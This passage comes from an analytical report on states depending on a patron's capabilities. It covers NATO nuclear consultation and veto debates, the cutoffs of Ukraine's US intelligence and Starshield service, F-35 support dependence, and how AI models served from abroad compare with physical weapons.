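Allies without a bilateral agreement wanted a say through NATO. In the early 1960s the United States promoted the *Multilateral Force*, a fleet of about 25 ships with 200 Polaris missiles and crews from several countries. Europeans wanted such a force mainly because they doubted that an American president would risk New York to defend Hamburg. But the president would have had a veto over this fleet too. Michaels recounts that nobody found a way around the veto or settled who would operate the force and how. By the mid-1960s NATO had dropped the idea.

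Proposals for voting were no more successful. In 1963 the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that five member states should decide by majority vote whether to use nuclear weapons in wartime. Three countries without nuclear weapons could then have ordered the use of American and British weapons even if the United States and Britain had both voted against it. Michaels calls this scarcely credible, with good reason.

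NATO settled for consultation. The *Athens guidelines* of May 1962 set out three cases. If the Soviet Union attacked with nuclear weapons, there would be very little opportunity to consult. If it launched a large conventional attack, the allies expected to consult. They agreed to require consultation before using nuclear weapons only if NATO could not stop a smaller or more ambiguous attack with conventional forces, so they had the most say in the least desperate case. At about the same time, the United States promised to consult its allies about nuclear use anywhere in the world if time permitted. During the Cuban missile crisis five months later, consultation within NATO was, in Michaels's words, "notable by its absence".

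In December 1966 the allies created the *Nuclear Planning Group* (NPG), in which defence ministers discuss nuclear policy. Every NATO member except France now belongs to it. In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight", though not a veto, to the countries most directly affected. These were the countries where the weapons would be used or from which they would be launched, and those supplying the warheads or the means of delivery.

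The United States resisted anything firmer. NATO's secretary general sent governments a questionnaire about how a decision would be made, and only the United States chose not to answer. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said in 1969 that detailed procedures could paralyse the alliance, and that the Soviets might notice and test its resolve. American officials also wanted to avoid a procedure that an enemy could block by destroying a single channel of communication. In 1974 Donald Rumsfeld told the allies that consultation "does not have as an objective the development of a collective view".

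Some allied officials, like the Americans, saw drawbacks to vetoes. West German officials expected that a delayed decision would mean a war fought deep inside their country, and they recognised that giving several countries a veto would weaken deterrence. In the mid-1950s some in the Danish government did not want a say in the decision, because they expected voters to press Denmark to refuse once they knew it had influence.

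### How a decision would run

The current procedures are secret. NATO's public statements and the Cold War accounts that Michaels collected suggest roughly the following sequence:

1. **The request.** A NATO commander who is losing a battle warns governments that he may need nuclear weapons, and then formally requests them. In 1982 NATO's commander in Europe, General Bernard Rogers, said he would send the request to NATO headquarters, all the defence ministers and the two nuclear powers at the same time. Allies can argue against it at this point but cannot withdraw it.
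2. **The allies' views.** During the Cold War, governments would have passed their views to the United States and Britain if time permitted. NATO's public position in 2022 was stricter: a nuclear mission required explicit approval from the NPG, which works by consensus. On paper, any member can stop the process here.
3. **The decision.** The American president decides whether to release American weapons. According to the same 2022 statement, a NATO mission also requires authorisation from the British prime minister. No ally can order the president to act. The Senate report that described the hosts' informal veto also noted that the chain of command did not require consultation with NATO before release.
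4. **The release.** American personnel receive the codes, unlock the bombs and hand them to allied crews. The United States can also keep the bombs and use its own aircraft.
5. **The flight.** A host government whose pilots are due to fly the mission can order them to stay on the ground. Allies that have promised refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences can withhold these.

NATO rehearsed the military steps towards nuclear use far more thoroughly than the political ones, which gave allies their chance to say no. An exercise in 1975 showed how long messages took to reach capitals. After another in 1977, American evaluators complained that players tended to skip the decisions needed to take 15 countries to war. No political authorities took part in the 1983 Able Archer exercise, in which NATO practised the move to nuclear weapons. At an earlier exercise, staff officers practised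 writing requests that made the situation sound desperate enough to win approval.

### The trade-off between control and credibility

Majnemer argues that NATO cannot both give its members a real veto and keep its nuclear threat fully believable. If every ally has to agree, an attacker can hope that at least one will refuse. Letting the United States act quickly and alone makes the threat more believable, but the United States may then use nuclear weapons from allies' territory against their wishes.

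The effect is large when many governments hold a veto. As an invented example, suppose an attacker thinks the president is 50% likely to order a nuclear strike from Europe. If one host must also agree, and is 95% likely to do so, the probability of a strike falls to about 48%. If all 30 other members of the NPG must agree, each independently and with the same 95% probability, it falls to about 11%. That is below the 20% needed in the earlier example of deterrence by punishment, so the threat would not deter the attacker. Real governments influence one another, so the effect of 30 vetoes would probably be smaller.

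Allies still want a veto over nuclear use, even though it weakens the threat that protects them. An enemy can attack a host country to destroy the bombs there, or to retaliate for a strike that the host opposed. Some governments also regard control over weapons on their soil as a matter of sovereignty, whatever the military consequences. Majnemer cites Sukin's South Korean survey as evidence that vulnerable allies fear nuclear use they don't want as well as abandonment.

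She then finds that most allies could not stop the United States in practice. Allies that do not host weapons could only withhold conventional support, which American forces could replace. Hosts have more options, but these depend on who flies the aircraft. At Ghedi in Italy, Italian crews would deliver an estimated 10 to 15 bombs, so the Italian government could stop them by ordering its pilots to stand down. At Aviano, also in Italy, American crews would deliver the 20 to 30 bombs. Turkey hosts another 20 to 30 at Incirlik, which American crews would also deliver, but it does not let the United States base the aircraft there permanently. The aircraft would have to fly in during a crisis or collect the bombs from elsewhere.

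A host could close its airspace or block the movement of American aircraft and crews. It is unclear whether any host would do this to its main protector during a war. Majnemer also notes that the United States could bypass a host that refused only to provide its pilots, by bringing in American aircraft or flying the bombs out.

Mattelaer sees less conflict between control and credibility. He argues that allies' participation makes the threat more believable because it is visible, involves several governments and shows that they accept the risks. He also says that the shared bombs can be used only if both the United States and the ally consent. This is true of bombs carried by the ally's aircraft, but Majnemer's examples show that it is not true of every bomb on allied soil. The two positions are partly compatible, because an ally that trains for the mission makes its readiness to take part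 more believable in peacetime but can still make the threat less believable if it hesitates in a crisis.

The hosts may hesitate. None of them now lies on NATO's front line, so they have less reason than Poland or the Baltic states to accept the risk of escalation. In a survey taken after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a majority of Germans and Dutch opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. Majnemer believes that NATO could tolerate vague procedures during the Cold War because allies trusted the United States, and that Donald Trump's threats against Canada and Greenland have weakened this trust. Her conclusions are tentative because several of the agreements with hosts are still secret. Her argument concerns only the bombs in Europe, and a president who could not use them would still have the missiles on American submarines.

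The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, finds it impossible to determine whether the treaty allows joint decision-making, because "control" could mean either some influence or complete power. The United States has maintained that the treaty would not apply in a war, but Hood concludes that it would, and that handing nuclear bombs to allied pilots would therefore violate it. Russia defends its deployment of nuclear weapons to Belarus, which began in 2023, by pointing out that the United States has done the same for decades.

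### South Korea's consultations

For a long time the United States had no equivalent in Asia of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (NPG). *Extended Deterrence Policy Committee* (Lewis, 2010) said that the United States had consulted Japan and South Korea about nuclear matters only occasionally, and that their forces would have no part in using the weapons. Lewis welcomed a new committee with South Korea but wondered what its members would talk about.

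In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea before using nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. The two governments also set up the Nuclear Consultative Group, which first met in Seoul that July (The White House, *Joint Readout of the Inaugural U.S.-ROK Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting*, 2023). There are no American nuclear weapons in South Korea, so Seoul cannot stop a strike by refusing to fly the mission.

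The Nuclear Consultative Group between the United States and South Korea has survived a change of president in both countries. It met in January 2025 under Joe Biden, then did not meet again until December, its first meeting in Donald Trump's second term (The Korea Times, *US reaffirms extended deterrence commitment to S. Korea under Trump's 2nd term*, 2025). At the sixth meeting, in June 2026, officials reviewed how they would consult in a nuclear crisis and how South Korean conventional forces would work with American nuclear ones. They also signed guidelines for protecting the information they share (U.S. Department of War, *Joint Press Statement on the Sixth Nuclear Consultative Group Meeting*, 2026). The seventh meeting was scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026 in Washington (The Korea Times, *S. Korea, US to hold strategic talks on NK nuclear deterrence*, 2026).

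South Korea has gained information and a regular opportunity to make its case. The American president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and none of these statements describes a way for Seoul to delay or prevent that decision. The eleven-month gap between meetings in 2025 also suggests that the patron can let a consultation body go months without meeting and break no promise.

### France and Britain since 2025

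Declining trust in the United States has led Europeans to look to France and Britain. In the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, the two countries said that their nuclear forces remain independent but could be coordinated. The French presidency and Britain's Cabinet Office lead this work. Kippen points out that the wording may commit the two countries to coordinate or only acknowledge that they could, and that it does not extend to NATO's plans.

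In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron offered other Europeans a larger role in French nuclear deterrence, under the name "forward deterrence". Selected allies can take part in French nuclear exercises and temporarily host French strategic aircraft, but France does not plan to station nuclear weapons on their territory, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026). France and Germany created a joint nuclear panel the same month (Höller, *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*, 2026). By July, a nuclear-capable French Rafale fighter had visited the German air base at Nörvenich (Höller, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*).

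Ten countries have since joined to varying degrees, including Britain, Germany, Poland and Finland, while Italy declined. Hindustan Times reports in *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check* that France has never given them an explicit guarantee. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his country wanted to get information and be involved, and that nobody knew where the project would end.

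France has dealt with Majnemer's trade-off by refusing to share any control. *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (Chatham House, 2026) stresses that the weapons, the chain of command and the decision to use them all remain French. France therefore does not need ten other governments to agree before it acts, but an attacker may still doubt that a French president would risk the destruction of Paris to defend Warsaw. France's partners accept that they could become targets without having a vote on whether the weapons are used.

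### The arrangements compared

The table compares each arrangement against the five rights from the beginning of this account. It uses "None known" because secret agreements may contain more.

| Arrangement | Access | Notice of withdrawal | Information | Consultation | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943–48 | Through a joint project | None | Wide, but limited on large plants | Through a joint committee | Over any use against others |
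| Britain and Skybolt, 1960–62 | Promised, then cancelled | A few weeks in practice | Technical | Mostly after the decision | None over cancellation |
| Britain and Polaris | Owned the missiles | Less urgent once delivered | Technical | With the US and NATO | Decided on its own use |
| NATO hosts | In war, if the US releases the bombs | None known | Partial | Yes, with "special weight" | On paper; in practice over their own pilots and bases |
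| Other NPG members | None | None known | Policy and planning | Yes, if time permits | On paper |
| South Korea | None | None known | Yes, under security guidelines | Yes | None |
| Partners in French forward deterrence | None | None known | Some | Bilateral talks | None |

Allies obtained a right to be consulted much more often than control they could enforce. Enforceable control came from owning the missile or from holding something the weapon needed, such as the aircraft, the crew or the base. An ally with only a written right of consent depended on the patron's good faith. The right that allies neglected most was advance notice that they would lose a weapon. They worried much more about how the weapons would be used than about losing them, although Britain's experience when the United States cancelled Skybolt suggests that they should have considered both.

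### What carries over to AI

Majnemer's trade-off applies almost unchanged to an AI-backed threat. If a partner could veto the patron's use of AI against a rival, the rival would have more reason to doubt the threat, and the patron would have the same reasons to refuse a veto that the United States had in NATO. The trade-off also applies to some forms of AI-equipped protection. A host can close its bases and airspace to the patron's forces, but it cannot easily stop them from using an AI model running in a data centre in Virginia.

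The trade-off reverses when an ally uses the patron's model directly. NATO's hosts wanted to be able to prevent the use of a weapon, whereas a state that defends its power grid with a patron's model wants to keep using the model and fears that the patron will withdraw it. If the state could block a withdrawal, an attacker would have to expect the defence to stay in place, so more control for the ally would strengthen deterrence. But the patron would lose the freedom to cut off a partner that behaved recklessly or let the model's abilities fall into the wrong hands. Nuclear history offers little precedent for such an arrangement, because no ally is known to have obtained the right to stop the United States from withdrawing its bombs.

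Consultation would also have to work differently. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so ministers could imagine meeting to discuss each use, but no council can review the thousands of requests a cyber agency may send to a model in a day. The allies would need standing rules on what they may use the model for and on what the patron must do before it changes or stops the service. Daily use would help the dependent state learn quickly whether the patron keeps its promises in ordinary times, though not what the patron will do in a war. NATO's members had no such routine test and could never find out whether the United States would really consult them.

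The best American argument against binding procedures was that missiles might arrive before the allies finished consulting. This rarely applies to the withdrawal of an AI service. No attack was under way when Australia lost Mythos in June 2026, and Washington could probably have called Canberra first. Speed would matter more if someone were already misusing the model or stealing its weights. An agreement could reserve immediate withdrawal for such cases, but Canada's experience suggests that the partners should check carefully which emergencies it lists.

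Britain's history suggests that an ally benefits from having some capability of its own. The United States resumed nuclear cooperation after Britain had built a bomb, and it softened the loss of the Skybolt missile when Britain was already making its own warheads. A dependent state with a respectable national AI model might likewise get better terms. The analogy is limited, however, because Britain's 1952 bomb remained a formidable weapon for years, while an AI model can fall far behind within months.

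One difference from the nuclear case favours states that depend on another's AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prevents even a willing patron from giving an ally control of nuclear weapons, but no comparable treaty prevents the United States or China from giving an ally joint control over an AI service, or even a copy of the weights. Their own laws and judgement of the risks stop them, and a government can change both more easily than it can renegotiate a treaty with almost every country in the world.

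## Past dependence on a patron's software, data and satellites

Unlike a nuclear bomb, which an ally can keep in a vault for years and still expect to work, satellite terminals, fighter jets and command software need a steady supply of signals, data or updates, often from the country that made them. A state may own this equipment, but a foreign supplier can make it less useful by withholding what it needs. A state that depends on an AI model hosted abroad is in much the same position.

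Some fears about this dependence have come true. The United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025, and in October 2026 Ukrainian drones lost their satellite link because someone on the American side had restricted it. Nobody has shown that the United States ever switched off an ally's fighter jets, navigation receivers or command software.

### Navigation signals

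The Global Positioning System (GPS) consists of satellites run by the American military. A receiver calculates its position from how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. The United States offers one signal to everyone for free and reserves an encrypted one for its own forces and approved allies. Until May 2000 it deliberately distorted the open signal, so that a civilian receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres. President Bill Clinton ended the distortion, but the military kept the ability to deny the open signal in a chosen region.

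There is no well-documented case of the United States denying GPS to an ally. Indian accounts say that Washington refused to provide GPS data when India fought Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, but there is little public evidence for this. The design of GPS also limits how selectively a patron can deny it. The satellites broadcast one way to every receiver below, so denying the open signal to one army also affects nearby airliners and ships. An AI supplier, by contrast, can suspend a single account without cutting off other users.

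The European Commission proposed Galileo, a satellite navigation system separate from the American GPS, in 1999, partly to help European industry and partly so that Europe would not depend on a foreign military. The Pentagon objected that Galileo's signals might overlap with its own military ones, and the two sides settled the dispute in 2004. Galileo began to offer services in December 2016, almost fifteen years after European ministers had approved it, and by then it had cost billions of euros. In July 2019 it failed for nearly a week because of a fault in its ground infrastructure, but most users hardly noticed because their receivers also used GPS. Europe now uses Galileo alongside GPS, and each system serves as a backup for the other.

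A partner can also lose access to a shared system. Britain helped pay for and build Galileo, but when it left the EU it lost its place in the part of the programme that provides an encrypted signal for governments. It studied building its own system, dropped the idea in 2020 and still relies on GPS. China has built its own system, BeiDou, and reportedly lets Pakistan's forces use the restricted military signal, which gives Pakistan a second patron besides the United States.

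### Fighter jets that need updates

Foreign operators of the F-35, a stealth fighter made by the American company Lockheed Martin, rely on American help. Before a mission, the crew loads a file of *mission data*, which describes the radars, missiles and aircraft the jet may meet. The jet's sensors compare what they detect with this file. Most foreign operators get their mission data from laboratories at an American air base in Florida, where some allied staff also work. The jets also need software updates, and spare parts circulate among the countries that fly them.

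In March 2025 a rumour spread that the United States could remotely disable exported F-35s. The Defense Post's *Pentagon Dismisses Claims of Remote ‘Kill Switch’ in Exported F-35s* links the rumour to the halt in American aid and intelligence for Ukraine that month. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme said, "There is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Switzerland's defence ministry had already said that nobody could block its jets from outside and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use them in its own defence. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* quotes the Swiss statement and finds no evidence of a switch.

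The officials' denials are believable, but they covered less than buyers had reason to fear. If Washington stopped supplying data and parts, the jets could still take off the next morning. They would gradually get worse at recognising an enemy who changed his radars, and more of them would be grounded for lack of parts. Xataka On calls this functionally equivalent to a kill switch, which goes too far because the owner would have time to fight, negotiate or look for parts elsewhere. Iran kept some of its American F-14 fighters flying for decades after the United States cut off support in 1979, by smuggling in parts and stripping other aircraft.

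Canada began to review its order for 88 F-35s, and Portugal's defence minister expressed similar doubts. Gizmodo points out that neither government mentioned a kill switch. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the "geopolitical environment".

In 2019 the United States expelled its ally Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and kept the undelivered jets that Turkey had already started paying for. Turkey then put more effort into developing its own fighter, which so far flies with American engines.

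### A week without American intelligence

A real halt in American support for Ukraine prompted the F-35 rumour. In early March 2025, a few days after Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky argued publicly at the White House, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and then stopped sharing intelligence. It also shut Ukraine out of a US government service that distributes commercial satellite images, including those of the American company Maxar. The government made that decision, and Maxar could not have kept the service open by itself. The United States resumed aid and intelligence sharing on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

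Within days of the pause, Russian troops retook much of the land Ukraine still held in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine's position there was already failing, so it is hard to say how much difference the pause made. France said it would keep sharing its own intelligence, and Ukraine could still get radar images from the Finnish company ICEYE, but these filled only part of the gap. Ukraine got the American service back by agreeing to what Washington wanted.

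American officials threatened to do the same again in October 2026. They told Ukraine's top commanders by telephone that they would end intelligence sharing and the sale of American weapons paid for by European allies if Ukraine kept striking Russian oil refineries, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US threatens to cut intel sharing, arms shipments to Ukraine*. On 12 October five Russian ballistic missiles struck Kyiv before the air-raid alert, killing two people and injuring nine. Zelensky said Ukraine's partners had not given their usual warning.

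It is not clear that anyone withheld the warning on purpose. UA.News' *The Great Political Game* (2026) reports that Ukraine's air force blamed a technical fault on the partners' side, and that its foreign minister said intelligence sharing with the United States was continuing. Someone waiting for an alert cannot tell a fault from a decision to withhold it. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a threat was made in October 2026, but does not establish that intelligence was cut a second time. The threat may have worked briefly. Ukraine stopped striking refineries for two or three days, though it had also said it would respect a truce if Russia did. It resumed the strikes when Russia kept attacking its power grid.

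### The speed limit on Ukraine's drones

Starlink, a network of more than 11,000 satellites owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, provides internet access through small terminals. Mediafax's *Pană globală a rețelei Starlink* reports that Ukraine has received over 50,000 of these terminals since 2022, nearly 30,000 of them from Poland. It also cites a Reuters report that Musk had the service switched off around Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in 2022. SpaceX disputed the Reuters report.

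Starlink has also failed by accident. One night in July 2025 a software fault cut off tens of thousands of users around the world, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces wrote that the network was down along the entire front. Service returned after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax's *Pana de rețea globală a Starlink a afectat comunicațiile militare ucrainene*. The commander called for other means of communication, but Ukraine was still heavily dependent on SpaceX fifteen months later.

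Ukraine also uses *Starshield*, a military version of Starlink that has stronger encryption and its own terminals but relies on the same satellites. On the night of 14 October 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began to disconnect when they moved faster than about 160 km/h, which cut off fast drones but not soldiers in trenches. A source in Ukraine's defence ministry said in UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026) that nobody had warned the army. Units cancelled missions that night, and the ministry set up backup channels.

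The limit hurt Ukraine's air defence most. Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at roughly 330 to 600 km/h, and Ukrainian sources say terminals must work at 450 km/h or more for interceptors to catch them, according to Сега's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026). Zelensky saw the restriction as retaliation for the strikes on Russian refineries. If it was, it would not have affected the drones that carry out those strikes. They do not use Starshield, because it does not work over Russia, according to the Reuters explainer *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*

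Accounts differ on who gave the order. Musk said the US government owned Starshield and the president had the final say over its limits. Trump denied any involvement, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the matter was up to SpaceX. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, while the Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave it himself. Musk later accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian network for offensive drone strikes, and said he had closed this "loophole".

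Ukraine had evidence that the speed limit on Starlink terminals was deliberate. Zelensky said that terminals had stayed connected when specialists tested them at 180 km/h inside the EU. American politicians from both parties criticised the restriction, and on 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry announced that the terminals were working at over 400 km/h again. It credited "direct dialogue" and Zelensky's firm stance (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*).

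The limit seems to have returned within three weeks. On 12 November Zelensky said units along the whole front had been recording it for several days, and that Russian drones had got through as a result. A Ukrainian official described restrictions of around 10% on the first day and 50% on the second, with every mission failing on the third. SpaceX called the claims false and said it had changed nothing, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine*. By late November the service was normal in Ukrainian-held territory but still restricted in Russian-occupied areas, where Ukraine wants to shoot down drones before they reach its cities. When the BBC asked who had decided this, Zelensky said it was "like ping-pong", with each side sending him to the other, according to UA.News' *Zelenskyy said there have been positive signals from the U.S. regarding Starshield*.

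This is close to the "soft kill switch" that Gupta describes for AI, but it was easier to detect because Ukraine could measure how quickly a terminal lost its connection.

### How far the cases generalise

These cases are well known because something went wrong or people feared it would. Years in which an ally's data arrives on time rarely make the news, so a dependent state cannot use these cases to estimate how often patrons withdraw services. The cases also overlap, since the cuts in intelligence and satellite service all involve Ukraine and one American president, who wanted a quick end to the war. Ukraine has no treaty that obliges the United States to defend it. Japan and Poland, which have such treaties, could reasonably expect better treatment, though perhaps less confidently than before.

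There is also a bias in the other direction, because if a government gives in to a private threat, no withdrawal follows and the public may never hear of it. The October threats became known because Ukrainian officials talked to journalists.

The cases are better evidence of what is possible than of what is likely. One clear example is enough to refute the claim that the United States would never cut off a partner during a war. The cases also show why average reliability misleads. Starshield was restricted for fast drones on ten of the 304 days from January to October 2026, so its availability for them was about 97%, ignoring ordinary faults. But those ten days came during Russian missile strikes and a quarrel with Washington, when Ukraine most needed the drones.

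### Looking for other satellites

Ukraine's closest alternative to Starlink is OneWeb, a network of about 600 satellites owned by the French company Eutelsat. Thousands of its terminals already work in Ukraine. However, Defence24's *Ukraine wants a European Starlink* reports that Eutelsat has sold all its available capacity there and that its terminals cost more than Starlink's. Eutelsat's chief executive says that drones can use the service, but experts cited in The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) consider it unsuitable for the front line.

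Ukraine lost its fast connections overnight, and the earliest of the larger projects to replace them is about two years away. ICEYE and the Finnish company Nokia have agreed to explore a satellite network with Ukraine's defence ministry and expect to launch their first satellites in 2028. The EU plans to launch IRIS², a constellation of 348 satellites, from 2029. Germany's armed forces want their own network of more than 100 satellites, at an estimated cost of €8–10 billion, and hope to have up to 40 working in 2029, according to Antena 3's *Starlink, varianta europeană*.

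Most alternatives to Starlink would also give Ukraine a new patron. *Ukraine’s Starlink woes spur Europe to look for Musk alternatives* (Ya Libnan, 2026) quotes Eutelsat's chief executive, who said on French television that he could not cut off a country alone because the decision would belong to the company's board. A board is less impulsive than one man, but Ukraine has no seat on it, and the French and British governments have invested in the network. Paying for the service does not guarantee a say in it either. Poland paid for many of Ukraine's Starlink terminals, but in October its foreign minister could only complain to Musk in public.

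### Command software

NATO has recently taken on a similar dependence. In March 2025 it bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir, only six months after setting out its requirements. Maven uses AI to combine satellite images, reports and other intelligence, so commanders can see what is happening and choose targets faster. Hundreds of analysts used to do this work, according to The Decoder's *Project Maven reaches Europe*. In June 2026 NATO declared the system ready for routine use across the alliance.

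Neither Palantir nor the US government is known to have restricted NATO's use of Maven or threatened to. The effect of a restriction would depend on terms that are not public. Software installed at a headquarters may keep running without its supplier, but it would miss updates and repairs, and staff would lose the help of the engineers who know it best. NATO would also have nothing comparable to switch to. Antena 3's *Țările europene din NATO vor să devină „suverane AI” față de SUA* reports that Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on adapting to new technology, said in May 2026 that as far as he knew Palantir had no competitor.

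CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* describes how several European governments are now trying to create competitors to Palantir. The German company Helsing presented a rival product, Clarity, in November 2026. France plans to have its own platform, Arcadia, ready for field use by mid-2027, and the Netherlands wants a European replacement for its Palantir software within two years. Germany has left Palantir off its shortlist. A person familiar with the German plans told Reuters that the remaining candidates could not match Palantir but should achieve about 80% of what was needed within a year, and would keep the data under national control. The 80% figure is an anonymous estimate for software Germany has not yet chosen, so it may prove optimistic.

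Poland, by contrast, has signed an agreement to buy Palantir software, according to El Español's *Japón se suma a la carrera militar de EEUU por la IA*. Because Poland borders Russia, it may benefit more from having a proven system now than from waiting for an independent one.

Vandier thinks Europe should begin by controlling its data rather than trying to build everything itself. He also wants NATO's systems to be open enough that members can change suppliers. This approach would be cheaper than a European Maven and would make a later switch easier, but it would not provide an immediate replacement if someone withdrew the software. In November, the head of the German army, Christian Freuding, raised another difficulty with separate national systems. Germany always fights in alliances, so whatever it buys has to work with what its allies use, and NATO's headquarters use Maven.

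## How AI models and computing power differ from physical weapons

Belgium hosts American nuclear bombs and flies American F-35s, and its agencies could also use an American AI model over a network. Belgium would depend on the United States in a different way in each case. The table compares a missile stationed on an ally's soil, an aircraft sold to the ally, and a model the ally accesses over a network.

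| Property | Stationed missile | Sold aircraft | Served model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs a factory and, for the warhead, nuclear material | Needs an aircraft industry | Takes minutes for whoever has the weights, which the user does not |
| Remote withdrawal | The patron can withhold the codes but has to fetch the missile | The supplier can stop parts and updates, with effects over months | The supplier or its government can stop it within hours |
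| Obsolescence | Over decades | Over years, faster without updates | Over months |
| Competition for capacity | The patron may move the missile elsewhere | Mainly over spare parts | All users share the same chips |
| What the supplier sees | Everything, because its own troops guard the missile | Orders for parts, and whatever data the jet sends back | Potentially every request and answer |
| Checking what arrived | The ally cannot open it | The owner can fly it and inspect it, but may not get the source code | The user sees only the answers |
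| Theft | Easy to notice, and yields one missile | Easy to notice, and yields one aircraft | Leaves the original in place, and yields as many copies as the thief can run |

A model run on the supplier's servers is worse for the dependent state than a physical weapon on most of these properties. But the dependent state gets each improvement as soon as the supplier installs it, and the supplier can equip a second ally without taking anything from the first except computing time.

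### Cheap to copy, expensive to run

Each new missile costs nearly as much as the last one, whereas almost all of an AI model's development cost goes into the first copy.

A model with 1.05 trillion *parameters*, the numbers that make up its weights, fills 1.05 terabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. The file fits on one portable disk, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it abroad in 14 minutes.

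Running the model is harder because the computer has to keep all the weights in the fast memory attached to its chips. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of this memory, and a typical machine has eight of them, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The weights fill 93% of that, leaving 78 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, which limits how many long documents it can handle at once. Storing each weight in half a byte would let the model fit on four chips but make it somewhat less accurate.

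To profit from stealing a model, a thief would also need hardware to run it. A single copy of the model in this example needs one machine, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and a criminal gang could afford that. The largest frontier models may need several such machines. Solicitors Journal (2026) argues that frontier models usually need hardware on the scale of a data centre, so a thief would need the resources of a large corporation or a state. That is true of a thief who wants to serve thousands of users. The article also points out that states are among the thieves governments worry about most, and many states have data centres.

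A patron therefore has reason to refuse to share weights even with a government it trusts. Suppose every site that stores them has a 2% chance of a successful theft each year. With ten allied sites, the annual chance of at least one theft is about 18%. The patron could not undo a theft by breaking with the careless ally.

### How many chips an ally's work would take

Suppliers measure the use of a model in *tokens*, the words and fragments of words that it reads and writes. A government programme that used 300 billion tokens in a 30-day month would need about 116,000 tokens a second on average.

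In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that each machine in its service, with eight Nvidia H800 chips, could on average read about 73,700 tokens a second, including repeated text it had already processed, or write about 14,800. If four-fifths of the government's tokens are text that the model reads, which is plausible if it searches large programs for flaws, reading takes 1.3 machines and writing takes 1.6, so three machines (24 chips) would be enough. If the model wrote all the tokens, it would need eight machines (64 chips).

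The real number would be higher, because demand is uneven and today's frontier models probably need more computation per token than DeepSeek's did. If peak demand is three times the average and each token takes four times as much computation, the total rises from 24 chips to 288. Both multipliers are guesses, and newer chips would reduce the total. Still, 288 is less than 1% of the chips India's national programme has installed.

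So a patron would free very little computing capacity by cutting off one such customer. Scarce capacity, which worried the US government in 2026, is a better reason for a cutoff when dozens of allies want the same service or when one ally's demand jumps during an attack.

A monthly allowance of 300 billion tokens is not large for a whole country. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets a limit of 100 million tokens for one simulated attack on a network of about 20 computers, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At that rate, the allowance would cover 3,000 such attacks, enough to probe networks with a total of about 60,000 computers.

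The bill would be small by military standards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices of $8 per million tokens for text the model reads and $40 per million for text it writes. With the same four-to-one ratio of text read to text written, 300 billion tokens would cost about $4.3 million a month, or less if much of the text were repeated. Two years at that rate would cost roughly as much as one F-35.

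### Six ways to supply a model

A supplier can serve a model from its own territory, run it in a data centre in the dependent state, or install it there on machines with no outside connection. It can also hand over the weights or leave them in *escrow*, where a third party keeps them and releases them under agreed conditions. The dependent state can also download an open-weight model without asking anyone.

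| Arrangement | Who can stop it | Who sees the data | Who supplies updates | What happens after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service from the patron's territory | The supplier and the patron's government | The supplier, and the patron's government by legal order | The supplier, automatically | It stops at once |
| Service from a data centre in the dependent state | The supplier, the patron's government and the dependent state | The same as above if the supplier runs the site | The supplier, automatically | It stops at once, unless the state can take over the site and unlock the weights |
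| Isolated installation | The dependent state, and the supplier if the licence has to be renewed | The dependent state | The supplier, on delivered disks | It runs without updates until the licence expires or the machines fail |
| Weights in escrow | The supplier can stop the normal service, and the third party can refuse to release the weights | The supplier at first, then the dependent state | The supplier at first, then nobody | There is a gap, then the state runs its own copy if it has the chips |
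| Weights handed over | The dependent state | The dependent state | The supplier, if it wishes | The copy still runs but falls behind |
| Open-weight model | The dependent state | The dependent state | Any developer that publishes a better model | The copy still runs, and the state can replace it with a newer one |

Hosting the servers in the dependent state gives it less control than governments may hope. Gupta notes that the American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. She cites a 2025 Canadian white paper warning that keeping data in the country no longer guarantees control over it. Local servers mainly help if the cables to the patron's territory are cut, or if the state is willing to seize the data centre. Seizing it would be useless if the supplier had encrypted the model's weights and kept the key.

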